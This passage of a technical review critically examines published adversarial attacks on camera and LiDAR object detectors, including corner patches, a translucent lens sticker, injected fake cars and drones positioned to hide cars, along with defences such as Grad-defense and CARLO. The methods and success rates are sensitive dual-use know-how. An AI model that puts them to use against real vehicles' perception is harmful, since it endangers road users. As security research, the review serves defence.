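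These reductions on road images are large, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the model's internals and pasted the patch digitally into the same corner of every image. The detector was trained on everyday photographs from Pascal VOC rather than driving data, and it received a square crop from the middle of each frame. The paper suggests that someone could print such a patch for a wall or a bumper, or show it on a hacked roadside billboard, but it reports no physical test.

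"Blindness" may also be too strong a word for the main result. The attack lowers the score for the right class and leaves objectness alone, so the detector may keep a box on a pedestrian but give it another label. Average precision for people would fall either way, but a car might still brake for the box. Saha and colleagues showed that relabelling is possible in a separate test, where they tried to make the detector assign a chosen false class to the objects in each photograph. The mAP measured against those false labels rose from 0 to 18.61%.

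A further variant is better evidence that boxes disappear, because it pushes the objectness scores themselves below 0.005, the threshold for keeping a box in these tests. It reduced mAP from 76.04% to 58.49%, but took 2,000 optimisation steps per image instead of 250. The paper claims that the main attack leaves other classes unaffected, but its tables report average precision only for the class under attack.

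### Changing the detector to test the explanation

If the attack works through spatial context, a detector that uses less context should resist it better. Saha and colleagues built several such versions of YOLOv2 as defences, and these also test the explanation. The table gives mAP under the universal attack.

| Version of YOLOv2 | No patch | With patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.85% | 56.24% | 20.61 |
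| Later filters reduced to 1×1 | 59.55% | 59.57% | none |
| Trained on out-of-context images | 65.67% | 60.35% | 5.32 |
| Grad-defense | 76.09% | 64.84% | 11.25 |
| Penalty on pixel gradients | 65.80% | 48.97% | 16.83 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 70.47% | 50.47% | 20.00 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps | 64.01% | 41.55% | 22.46 |

A 1×1 filter computes each cell from only the cell at the same position in the previous layer. When every layer after the 16th used such filters, those layers no longer mixed neighbouring positions, so the network's receptive fields stayed much smaller. The attack then had no effect. This confirms that the patch needs a path to the outputs it is meant to change, which is nearly true by definition. It is weak evidence about what the original network uses that path for.

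The change also lowered accuracy by 17 points even without an attack. Average precision fell from 87.59% to 54.52% for trains and from 76.96% to 43.04% for sofas, but only from 79.47% to 73.98% for cars. Trains and sofas often fill much of a photograph, so the smaller receptive fields probably no longer covered the whole object. That would lower accuracy even in a detector that makes no use of the background, so the 17-point drop does not measure the value of context.

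Grad-defense is meant to avoid this by adapting the limit to each object. During training it measures how strongly each position in the 16th layer influences a detection:

βᵢⱼ = Σₖ | ∂yᶜ / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ |

β̂ᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ

Here yᶜ is the confidence that box B holds an object of class c, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature k at position (i, j). The sum over k adds up the influence of all features at that position, and the second line scales the result so that all positions together sum to 1. Training then adds this term to YOLO's usual loss:

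L = −Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈B β̂ᵢⱼ

If 70% of the influence lies inside the box, L is −0.7. It reaches its minimum of −1 when all of the influence does. A large object has a large box, so the network can still use the whole object. The term needs no annotations, so it also works on unlabelled images.

Grad-defense kept almost all of the original accuracy and reduced the damage from 20.61 points to 11.25. Against patches made for individual images, it reduced the damage from 20.62 points to 14.52. The group generated patches against each model separately, so the improvement does not come from testing the new model with patches made for the old one.

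More than half of the damage from universal patches remained under Grad-defense. Its penalty makes the network less sensitive to small feature changes on training images, but a patch can cause much larger changes. The 1×1 network resisted the attack even though the filters in its first 16 layers kept their usual size, so the patch's influence seems to spread mostly in the later layers. Grad-defense weakens the connections in those layers but does not remove them. Applying a similar penalty to the pixels instead of the 16th layer gave worse results both with and without a patch, so Grad-defense depends a good deal on where the penalty acts.

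Training on out-of-context images tests the role of learned associations more directly. The researchers cut objects out of some training photographs, pasted them into others and blurred the edges. The network's structure and receptive fields stayed the same, but the surroundings became a less reliable guide to the object. The attack then lowered accuracy by 5.32 points instead of 20.61. This is the best evidence in the paper that learned associations matter, although the paper presents the method only as a weaker defence because it also lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. The improvement may instead have come from the network learning to tolerate foreign pieces of image, including patches, because it saw such pieces pasted into its training photographs.

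Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, did not help. Each new patch takes so long to compute that the version with 2,000 steps ran for almost six days and still performed badly.

Two other defences leave the detector unchanged and target the patch in the image. The first uses a separate network to recognise patched images, which it did with 98.27% accuracy. When the attacker optimised the patch to fool that network too, its accuracy fell to 5.54% and YOLOv2's mAP was still only 57.66%. The second blurs the image, which raised mAP under attack from 56.24% to 71.53%, but mAP fell to 53.25% when the attacker included the blur in the optimisation.

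### Learned context or overpowered features

Saha and colleagues conclude that reliance on context makes detectors vulnerable. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that the attack works through features from outside the bounding box. A patch could work this way by resembling surroundings in which the target rarely appears. It could also produce feature values extreme enough to distort nearby calculations, regardless of what the patch resembles. The 1×1 filters would stop both kinds of patch, and Grad-defense would weaken both.

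The controls are some evidence against the idea that the patch works by providing misleading context. If unusual surroundings were enough, the patch of out-of-context image content should have lowered mAP, but it stayed at 75.93%. However, the optimised patch may exaggerate cues that are weak in natural images.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found direct signs of extreme features in image classifiers. In an early layer of the classifier ResNet-50, a patch changed the feature vectors at its own position by 1.05 times the average length of the clean image's feature vectors. In the last layer, the change was 3.39 times the average length. The classifier averages the vectors from all positions before it chooses a class, so one very long vector can decide the result. Capping the length of the vectors made the classifiers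 more robust.

A detector does not average over the whole image in this way. Yu and colleagues also found that the change decayed quickly with distance from the patch, which makes it harder to explain how extreme features alone would affect an object on the other side of the image. Neither explanation is clearly sufficient for convolutional detectors.

The case for overpowered features is stronger for transformer detectors. In *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues attacked DETR, which represents the image as a set of tokens and lets them exchange information through attention:

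Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Each token has a query, a key and a value, and d is the length of the queries and keys. The network compares each query with all the keys, uses a softmax to convert the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, one token can easily dominate the average. If there are 1,000 tokens and one key scores 10 higher than all the others, it receives about 96% of the weight.

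The attack optimises the patch so that its key scores highly with almost every query, which draws the attention of the whole image to the patch. A patch covering 0.5% of the image reduced DETR's mAP on COCO to below 3%. A patch that small cannot cover many objects, and its relative area is about a twelfth of that used by Saha and colleagues. The method does not depend on an association between the target and its usual surroundings. It is a digital white-box attack with the patch in a fixed position, so the result is better evidence about the architecture than about danger on the road.

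Lovisotto and colleagues also explain why ordinary attacks can miss this weakness. In most layers, the gradient through the attention weights is about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so the optimisation mostly works through the values. They therefore define their loss directly on the scores between queries and keys. A robustness test that uses a standard loss could make such a detector look safer than it is.

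### Objects that belong together

If detectors learn context, different detectors should learn similar associations, because photographs of tables tend to contain chairs. An attack consistent with these associations should then transfer better to an unknown detector. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) tested this. The attack is not indirect, because it makes faint changes across the whole image, including the target, but it is useful here because it separates plausible from implausible context.

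The attacker wants the detector to label an object falsely, for example a bird as a table. He first measures how often classes appear together in a large set of photographs, and their usual distances and sizes. He then creates "helper objects" that match these patterns, by changing the labels of other objects in the image or adding false detections. To turn the bird into a table, he might relabel a second bird as a chair and add another chair nearby. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) proposes using the same patterns to detect attacks, by checking whether the detections in an image are consistent with one another.

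Cai and colleagues optimised the changes on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 and tested them on six other detectors, using 500 photographs from each of two datasets. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the false class with an IoU above 0.3. They compared attacks without helpers, with random helpers and with helpers chosen by co-occurrence. The table gives the success rates averaged over the six other detectors, with each pixel value changed by at most 20.

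| Photographs | No helpers | Random helpers | Plausible helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| COCO | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |

Plausible helpers did best, but random ones provided about two thirds of the gain on Pascal VOC and almost four fifths on COCO. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, because the method adds one helper at a time until the unknown detector gives the false label, for up to six tries. Comparing plausible helpers with random ones is fairer, and plausible helpers lead by 5.4 points on Pascal VOC and 2.5 on COCO. Learned associations between objects appear to matter, but they account for much less than the full gain.

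A follow-up, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022), tests the approach without repeated tries. With pixel changes of up to 30, the context-aware attack succeeded in 41.4% to 49.6% of cases on three black-box detectors, compared with 26.4% to 28.8% for an attack that ignores context. Extra tries therefore cannot be the only reason that changing other objects as well helps.

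### A painted car among unpainted ones

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *CCA*, asked whether a pattern painted on one car could make a detector miss the unpainted cars around it. This attack is fully indirect, and the pattern is on a 3D object in the street instead of a flat square in the corner of a photograph.

They worked in a simulated city centre built with a game engine. The simulator does not provide gradients, so they searched for the pattern by trial and error. At each step they painted the car with random variations of the current pattern, photographed the scene from many positions, and averaged the detector's scores for the unpainted cars. They moved the pattern towards the variations that gave lower scores. They optimised the pattern at 18 locations and tested it at 18 others, with 20 camera directions at each.

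The comparison with other paint is well designed because the painted car had the same shape and position in every condition, so it always covered the same parts of the scene. The table gives the mean confidence for the other cars at the test locations.

| Detector | Ordinary car colours | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 57.10% | 54.06% | 53.25% |
| Mask R-CNN | 48.87% | 48.79% | 47.97% |
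| FCOS | 34.02% | 33.77% | 33.60% |

The optimised pattern gave the lowest confidence on all three detectors, but the differences were tiny. On YOLOv3, a random pattern accounted for most of the reduction, and optimisation lowered the confidence by only another 0.81 points. The share of images in which the best-fitting car box had an IoU above 0.5 fell from 61.77% with the random pattern to 60.48% with the optimised one, a difference of about five of the 360 test images. Hu and colleagues do not report the variation between repeated runs, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance. They show heat maps in which YOLOv3 responds less strongly to the unpainted cars, but only for a few selected scenes.

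They then reversed the objective and looked for a pattern that makes the other cars easier to detect. The paper claims that this pattern outperformed both random patterns and ordinary colours, but in its own results for YOLOv3 at the test locations, mean confidence was lower with the pattern (54.97%) than with ordinary paint (57.10%).

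## 2020 to 2023: attacks that work by partly covering the target

The corner patches of Saha and colleagues left every target fully visible. Partly covering a target makes it easier to hide from the detector, but the result is harder to interpret because a plain piece of cardboard can also hide a target.

### What an occluder does to a detection

An occluder is anything in front of the target that hides part of it, leaving the detector with less evidence. If a board covers a pedestrian from the waist down, the detector has to recognise the person from the upper body alone.

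A pattern on the board can also disturb the features that the network computes for the visible part of the pedestrian, because the receptive fields of those features include the board. An indirect patch works the same way, but the board is much closer to the pedestrian, so its pattern should have more effect than the same pattern on a bench down the street.

The occluder can also cause a missed detection during post-processing. If the network detects both the occluder and the target, NMS may delete the target's box because the two boxes overlap.

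A plain occluder of the same size in the same place is again the control for isolating the pattern's effect. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 10% of frames with nothing in front of it, 35% with a grey card and 60% with a patterned card. The patterned card raises the miss rate by 50 percentage points, but only 25 of those come from the pattern. One plain card is not quite enough as a control because its colour also matters, as the white and grey patches in the earlier YOLOv5 test showed.

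Researchers cannot use this control to tell whether the pattern disturbed the target's features or made non-maximum suppression (NMS) delete the target's box, since the pattern may have changed the box that the detector draws around the occluder. To tell which happened, they have to look at the candidate boxes before NMS. If the target's box is still there with a good score, NMS removed it.

### How one box deletes another

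Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *Learning non-maximum suppression*, explain why detectors need NMS. A detector scores each candidate box largely independently, and two boxes that overlap heavily contain almost the same pixels, so both get high scores. NMS treats such boxes as one object, which is wrong when one object is standing behind another.

Two pedestrians, one partly behind the other, might each have a box 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, with the boxes offset sideways by 40 pixels. The boxes share 60 × 200 = 12,000 pixels and together cover 28,000, so their IoU is 0.43. If NMS deletes boxes above an IoU of 0.45, it keeps both.

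Now suppose the front pedestrian carries something that makes the detector widen the front box by 20 pixels towards the rear one. The shared area grows to 16,000 pixels, while the total stays at 28,000 because the added strip lies inside the rear box. The IoU is now 0.57, and if the front box has the higher score, NMS deletes the rear box, even though the detector's confidence in the rear pedestrian hasn't changed. In this example, widening the front box by more than 3 pixels would have been enough.

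Two pedestrians can also be too close together without anyone interfering. For two boxes of equal size and width w, offset sideways by d,

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

With a threshold of 0.45, the detector loses one of the two whenever d is less than about 38% of w. *Weighted boxes fusion* (2019) shows this in a photograph of racehorses running side by side, where only one box remains at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold keeps more neighbours but also more duplicates. *Repulsion Loss* (2017), a paper on detecting pedestrians in crowds, reports this trade-off, with more false positives at a higher threshold and more missed people at a lower one. Hosang and colleagues conclude that no fixed threshold can avoid the trade-off when objects are close together. They propose a network that processes neighbouring boxes together and lowers the scores of the duplicates.

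An attacker could exploit this only under fairly narrow conditions. NMS usually compares boxes within one class, as *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes it, so a litter bin's box cannot delete a pedestrian's box unless the detector mistakes the bin for a person. The front box also needs the higher score. When the deletion succeeds, a box for a person remains in nearly the same place, so a car would probably slow down anyway. The rear pedestrian would not count as hidden under the strict PASR measure, which requires that no box overlaps the target. The danger is greater if the two people then separate, because the car has not been able to track the rear one's movement.

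*Daedalus* (2019) attacks NMS by shrinking the overlaps between boxes, so that NMS keeps the redundant ones and the output fills with false objects. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) instead adds so many phantom boxes that NMS takes longer to process each frame, while the real objects stay detected. Neither paper provides evidence that the widened box above works as an attack, so it remains a calculation about how NMS behaves.

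### Covered objects without an attacker

Detectors miss many partly covered objects that nobody has tampered with. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025), King, Leeds and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on photographs of ten grocery products in a home, often heavily covered by other objects or in shadow. Its recall on similar test photographs was 70.3%.

They then tried to use context to make up for the missing evidence. In one version, a separate network first identified the scene, such as a cupboard, a counter or a refrigerator, then passed the image to a copy of YOLOv3 trained only on that scene. Recall rose to 85.5%. In a second version, they kept the original detector and multiplied its class scores by how often each product appears in each scene, which raised recall only to 71.0%. Knowing which products belong in which scene seems to have helped little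 on its own. The specialised copies may have done better partly because each had fewer products to tell apart, as several products never appeared in the cupboard.

The dataset has only 500 photographs, which show covered products rather than traffic scenes, so the percentages are weak evidence about pedestrians. Still, the experiment suggests that surroundings become more useful when part of an object is hidden. If so, partly covered objects should also be more vulnerable to a misleading pattern nearby, but King and colleagues did not test attacks.

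### A sticker on the camera lens

An attacker who covers the camera lens does not need physical access to any particular target. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) describes a small transparent lens sticker with a few coloured, blurry ovals, meant to hide every stop sign the camera sees while leaving other objects detectable.

A pattern on a lens cannot be as detailed as one on a printed board, since nobody can align it with individual pixels. The optimisation therefore adjusts only the position, size, slant and colour of each oval. The sticker changes a pixel of the image as follows:

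new pixel = (1 − α) · original pixel + α · sticker colour

Here α is the opacity at that point. It is highest in the middle of an oval and close to zero at its edge. The scene remains visible through the sticker, so the sticker weakens the evidence for a sign without removing it.

The attacker minimises a loss with four weighted terms. The largest weight is on the stop sign's confidence. The next term is the IoU between the predicted and true boxes, so that any remaining box fits badly. A third term penalises changes in the confidence of other classes, and a small fourth term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

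Unlike a patterned bench, the sticker moves with the camera and covers the same part of every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to allow for changing distances and angles between pattern and camera. The signs still move through the frame, so the optimisation has to account for all their likely positions.

Zolfi and colleagues optimised the ovals against YOLOv5 on two sets of road images and tested them on a third, made up of frames from driving videos in the United States. In the digital test, average precision for stop signs fell from 95.17% to 52.7% with eight ovals and a maximum opacity of 0.4. For seven other classes, including cars and people, it fell from 100% to 82.69%. The starting score for those classes was 100% only because YOLOv5 itself had produced their annotations.

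Making the sticker more opaque hid more stop signs from the detector but also made it worse at detecting other classes. At a maximum opacity of 0.1, average precision was 93.85% for stop signs and 98.26% for the other classes. At 0.9, it fell to 36.55% and 70.45%, and a driver or mechanic could more easily notice the sticker.

For the physical test, they printed the sticker, put it on a webcam and pointed the webcam at a computer screen showing the driving videos. The table gives the share of objects that the detector failed to report with a confidence of at least 0.4. The random sticker had the same number of ovals, but their positions, slants and colours were random.

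| Sticker on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Solid red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Solid cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Zolfi and colleagues emphasise that the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects with the optimised sticker. The sticker made it miss 42.27% of stop signs, their headline figure, but random ovals made it miss a fifth, so nearly half of the effect requires no optimisation. Optimisation made the attack more selective, roughly doubling the misses for stop signs while hardly changing them for everything else.

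It is unclear how much of that gain comes from disturbed features, because the random ovals were in different places. Stop signs in American driving videos tend to appear in the same part of the frame, to the right of the road. An optimised sticker could do well by putting its darkest ovals there, which would remove evidence of the sign rather than disturb its features. A control with the same ovals in the same positions but with random colours would better separate the two explanations.

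The sticker made for YOLOv5 also lowered average precision for stop signs on other detectors, from 94.31% to 54.53% on Faster R-CNN and from 81.54% to 57.36% on YOLOv2. These tests did not include a random sticker for comparison, so the drops don't establish that the sticker's specific pattern transfers between detectors. Dirt on a lens would also degrade the results of any detector using that camera.

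The 42.27% refers to individual appearances of signs in the video frames, not whole signs. Zolfi and colleagues observed that in most scenes the detector did find the sign, but very late. This can be nearly as bad as missing it, since a car needs time to brake. A screen filmed by a webcam is also an easier setting for the attack than a road in some respects, because the brightness is constant and the sticker stays clean and dry.

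They also put solid-coloured films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a cyan film, the driver assistance system displayed a red traffic light as green, and with a red film it did not detect a stop sign. This was the study's only test on a real vehicle, and it did not use the optimised pattern. It shows a separate weakness in the system, which had no effective check for a tinted lens.

The attacker needs direct access to the camera, for example at a supplier, which removes much of the appeal of an indirect attack. A sticker on a car's lens would not be mistaken for street art, and whoever cleans the windscreen may remove it. However, one sticker affects every stop sign on the car's route, while a pattern on a bench affects only one junction.

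### How LiDAR detectors treat missing points

Many automated vehicles also carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time each pulse takes to return. Each pulse yields at most one point, on the nearest solid surface in its direction, and the points together form a 3D map called a point cloud. Paint and print affect LiDAR much less than they affect a camera. An occluder also appears in the point cloud, so a board that hides a pedestrian still gives the vehicle reason to stop.

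*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attacks that use a device to send signals into the sensor from attacks that use objects or patches. The distinction is important for LiDAR because an attacker with a laser can inject points where there is nothing, while an attacker who only places objects has to work with real reflections.

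The most informative study of occlusion in LiDAR uses injected points to create a false car, not to hide a real one. It started from an unexplained result in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), which used white-box optimisation to make a detector report an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. About 60 injected points were enough, although a real car at that distance produces around 2,000.

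Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, suspected that the detectors accept so few points as a car because real cars sometimes produce few points. A distant car does, and so does a car behind another car, because the front car blocks most of the pulses. A detector has to recognise both, but an unobstructed car 6 metres ahead cannot produce so few points.

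To test this, they took the LiDAR points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved each car to 5 to 8 metres ahead of the sensor, with nothing in between. All three detectors, Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN, still reported every one of these impossible cars. In 99.5% of cases the confidence changed by less than 10%. They repeated the test with 100 cars from more than 30 metres away, and the detectors again reported all of them.

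Sun and colleagues attribute the result to convolutional layers, which respond most strongly to local patterns. In 3D space, a partly hidden car may be many metres behind the car that hides it, so the network learns to infer the whole car from its visible points, regardless of whether anything is hiding the rest. Camera detectors often use surroundings that have no causal connection with the object, as the previous section described, but these detectors did not use the object in front, which physically explains why only some of the car's points are visible.

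The attacker injects the sparse points of a partly hidden car into the space just ahead of the vehicle, without any knowledge of the model. Sun and colleagues simulated this on about 15,000 KITTI scans, injecting no more points than their laser equipment could produce. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported a vehicle at the chosen place above its default confidence threshold. Attempts with more than 60 points succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors. They tried physical injection only in preliminary laboratory tests.

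Training on such false cars helped little. It lowered the attack's success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but average precision on the hardest real cars dropped by more than 10%. That drop would be expected if the networks became more likely to reject any car with few lidar points. Real cars in KITTI's hard category are largely hidden or cut off, and they are harder to detect even without an attack. PointPillars then reaches an average precision of 86.56% on easy cars and 72.09% on hard ones, and PointRCNN reaches 88.80% and 77.64%.

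A check based on physics worked much better. The tool that Sun and colleagues built, CARLO, looks at the cone of laser pulses that pass through a predicted box and calculates

g = points behind the box / all points in the cone

A solid car stops most pulses, so if many have reached surfaces behind a supposed car, it cannot be solid. For unclear cases, CARLO also measures how much of the bounding box's volume the sensor has found to be empty. CARLO reduced the attack's mean success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were false, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away.

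They also built a detector that first scores each point in the sensor's front view. In that view, an occluder and the object behind it appear next to each other, so the network has a chance to learn the connection between them. The mean attack success rate fell further, to 2.3%. Simply adding the front view to existing designs had not helped, because the other view dominated the result.

None of this protects against hiding attacks. CARLO only checks boxes that the detector has produced, so it can delete a false box but cannot restore a missing one.

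### Objects placed around a car

If 60 injected points can create a false detection of a car, a few points in the right places might also hide a real one. *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ordinary reflecting objects, such as drones, instead of a laser, to avoid the precise aiming that injection requires when the victim vehicle is moving.

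They also wanted to avoid specially shaped objects. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) had optimised the shape of a 3D-printed object so that the detector missed the object itself, which makes the target and the manipulated object the same thing. Another earlier method put a specially shaped object on a car's roof to hide the car. Zhu and colleagues optimise only *where* the objects are:

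minimise |X| subject to L(X) < C

X is the set of locations, and |X| is the number of locations in it. L(X) is the highest confidence, when there are points at those locations, of any box whose IoU with the target car is above 0.1. C is the detection threshold, here 0.7. The attacker needs the model's outputs but not its internals. The attack tries many random sets of locations, keeps the sets that lower the confidence most, and discards the locations that contribute little.

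The search covered only the space above the car, 4 metres by 4 metres and 1 metre high, so the objects float over the target and do not stand in front of it. In the digital tests, Zhu and colleagues added points to the scan without removing any, which means the detector still had every point from the car. By this report's definition, the attack is indirect. It is a useful comparison for the occlusion-based attacks because missing points from the car cannot explain the result.

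On 200 KITTI scans, the attack hid the target from PIXOR in 93% of cases, using about five locations on average. PIXOR is a bird's-eye-view (BEV) model, which converts the point cloud into a map seen from above. More than half of the successful cases needed two or fewer locations. A smaller search, with 20 candidate locations per attempt instead of 50, succeeded in 77% of cases. The success rate on other detectors was 71% for VoxelNet, 74% for PointPillars and 89% for F-PointNet.

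The rule for success is stricter than in many camera studies, since even a badly fitting box counts as a detection. But the confidence threshold of 0.7 is high, and with a lower one the same points would have hidden fewer cars.

Zhu and colleagues also mapped which locations matter. Points near the edges of the car lowered the detector's confidence most, and points over the middle of the roof had less effect. The researchers think points near the edges distort the outline that the network uses to recognise a car. Points in the least harmful locations raised the confidence slightly. This result serves as a control, like a plain occluder in a camera test, and shows that not just any stray points near a car will hide it.

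Moving the points by up to 40 centimetres in random directions hardly changed the success rate. A 15-centimetre shift lowered the success rate of the specially shaped roof object from 77% to 43%, but that of the arbitrary objects only from 82% to 78%.

In the physical test, two commercial drones hovered over a car, each producing three to five LiDAR points. A second car with a LiDAR on its roof approached from 30 metres to 5 metres away at about 2 metres per second, in two locations and from three directions. PIXOR missed the target in 88.5% of 801 scans. When the second car approached from directly behind, PIXOR missed the target in every scan beyond 20 metres and in 82% of scans within 15 metres. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to a closer car producing more points.

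The long-range results are more worrying because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop with firm braking, so a detection at 10 metres comes too late. At close range, a sensor that scans ten times a second would still yield one or two detections per second on average, and a system that combines successive scans might be able to use them.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who had rehearsed the approach with a LiDAR on the same streets, could query the model, and knew which car he wanted to hide. Two drones hovering just above a car's roof are conspicuous, although they can leave within seconds. The experiment also tested a detector on its own. The car's points were all still in the scan, so a vehicle that treats unexplained points as obstacles might have stopped without recognising a car.

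A mirror placed in front of an obstacle can hide it from LiDAR without producing points at the mirror's own position, which a cardboard box cannot do. The mirror sends the laser pulse off in another direction, and the sensor records whatever the pulse eventually hits as if it lay straight ahead, behind the mirror. According to *MirrorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, Yahia and colleagues showed that a flat mirror can both erase real obstacles and add false ones. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, because the error is already in the measurements that every later part of the system uses. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, lists material and positioning among the main requirements for attacks with reflective objects.

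## 2024: changing one real object to hide another

Hu and colleagues' painted car barely affected how well detectors found the cars around it. Saha and colleagues explained their attack by spatial context, but they pasted their patches into a corner of the image. Neither study tested whether an attacker could change one ordinary object to hide another of their choice, as in the patterned bench example. Li and Shafto tested this with five detectors and thousands of photographs.

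### Random pairs of objects

They used photographs from the 5,000 test images of COCO. They first ran each detector on the unaltered photograph and kept the objects it found correctly, with an IoU and a confidence of at least 0.3. From these they randomly drew a target object and a manipulated object whose boxes did not overlap. One pair was a bottle (the target) and a sandwich, and another was an oven and a sink. The random draw makes the results more informative than a few chosen demonstrations, because it shows how often the attack works on pairs not chosen for being easy.

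The attacker could change any pixel inside the manipulated object's bounding box but none outside it. Li and Shafto optimised the pixels with TOG (Targeted Objectness Gradient), a variant of PGD for detectors, and compared three attacks. The vanishing attack, which is the hiding attack described earlier, aims to make the detector output its normal list of objects without the target. The mislabelling attack keeps the target's box in the list but gives it a random wrong class. The untargeted attack raises the loss on the whole list, so it tries to disturb every object in the photograph, and Li and Shafto then checked whether the target was among those disturbed.

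Each combination of detector, attack and number of optimisation steps used 4,000 photographs. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer reported the target correctly at the 0.3 thresholds. This criterion seems to apply to all three attacks, because in one of the paper's examples of a successful mislabelling attack, the detector stops reporting a person instead of giving them a new label.

Li and Shafto show the success rates only in a graph. The table gives estimates for 200 steps, calculated from the coefficients and standard errors in their regression tables.

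| Detector | Stages | mAP on COCO | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | One | 33.7 | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| SSD | One | 29.5 | 32% | 21% | 22% |
| RetinaNet | One | 36.5 | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two | 37.4 | 4% | 1.5% | 9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | Two | 40.3 | 7% | 3% | 6% |

An attacker who knows everything about YOLOv3 can hide a randomly chosen object in about a third of photographs by changing another randomly chosen object. Against RetinaNet and the two-stage detectors, all three attacks fail more than nine times out of ten.

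The experiment has no control in which random noise fills the same box, so some of the lowest success rates could come from any disturbance to the image. Comparing different numbers of attack steps partly makes up for this. Li and Shafto ran every attack with 10, 50, 100 and 200 steps, and scaled the step size so that a pixel could change from black to white in each case. More steps raised the success rate for every detector and attack. Even on Faster R-CNN, the odds of a successful vanishing attack were about three times as high after 200 steps as after 10, so the details of the pattern matter.

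They also repeated the experiment with the change to each pixel limited to 5% of the colour range, and success rates fell only slightly. A person would hardly notice such a change to a sandwich or a sink, but it would probably be lost in printing, like the faint background rectangles of 2018.

### What makes a target easy to hide

Li and Shafto used logistic regressions to test whether each of ten factors changes the odds that an attack succeeds. The three that matter most for an attacker are the detector's confidence in the target, the size of the manipulated object and its distance from the target.

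Low confidence helps because of how detectors calculate scores. Many convert an unbounded number z, the logit, into a score s between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so z = ln( s / (1 − s) )

The attacker's pattern changes the target's logit. A target with a confidence of 0.45 has a logit of −0.20, and the threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a logit of −0.85, so the pattern has to lower the logit by 0.65. A target with a confidence of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, which has to fall by 3.79, almost six times as much.

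In the regressions, higher initial confidence in the target lowers the attack's odds of success for all 15 combinations of detector and attack, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In the vanishing attack, raising the confidence from 0.45 to 0.95 lowers the odds by nearly four fifths on RetinaNet but only by about a third on YOLOv3. When a pattern works on YOLOv3, it apparently often pushes the score far below the threshold, so a high starting score gives the target little protection.

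Manipulating a larger object gives the attacker more pixels to change, and it raised success in every combination except mislabelling on Faster R-CNN. A shorter distance between the manipulated object and the target raised success in every combination, as expected if most of an output's effective receptive field lies close to the target. Because larger objects also tend to be closer to the target, the regressions include both size and distance to separate their effects.

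Two of Li and Shafto's predictions held only in some cases. They expected objects from classes that a detector recognises poorly to be easier targets. After they controlled for the detector's confidence in each target, higher class accuracy went with less success in five combinations but more success in four. They also expected mislabelling to work better when the detector already gave the intended wrong class some probability. This was true only for RetinaNet, and the relationship was reversed on YOLOv3. These mislabelling results are less surprising if an attack can succeed without producing the intended label.

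### Choosing the pair deliberately

Because a real attacker would not choose objects at random, Li and Shafto repeated the experiment under three conditions: the target's confidence was below 0.5, the manipulated object's box filled more than 25% of the image, and the two objects were less than 25% of the image apart. They tested each combination of these conditions on 200 photographs.

With all three conditions, the vanishing and mislabelling attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. The untargeted attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN.

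These rates apply only to targets that the detector had found with low confidence, between 0.3 and 0.5. At YOLOv3's default threshold of 0.5, the detector would not have reported any of them even without the attack. The results are more relevant to a system that keeps low-scoring boxes, for example to track a distant pedestrian whose score is still rising as the car approaches.

In the untargeted results, a misplaced box counts as a success once its IoU with the target falls below 0.3, although a car might still slow down for it. In the RetinaNet example, the attacker changes a large chair, and the detector then misplaces the boxes for people and other chairs. In a Faster R-CNN example, the detector misses a kite and a baseball but also reports bananas that are not there. Attacks with these side effects are of little use to an attacker who wants one stop sign to disappear unnoticed.

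### Why some detectors resist better

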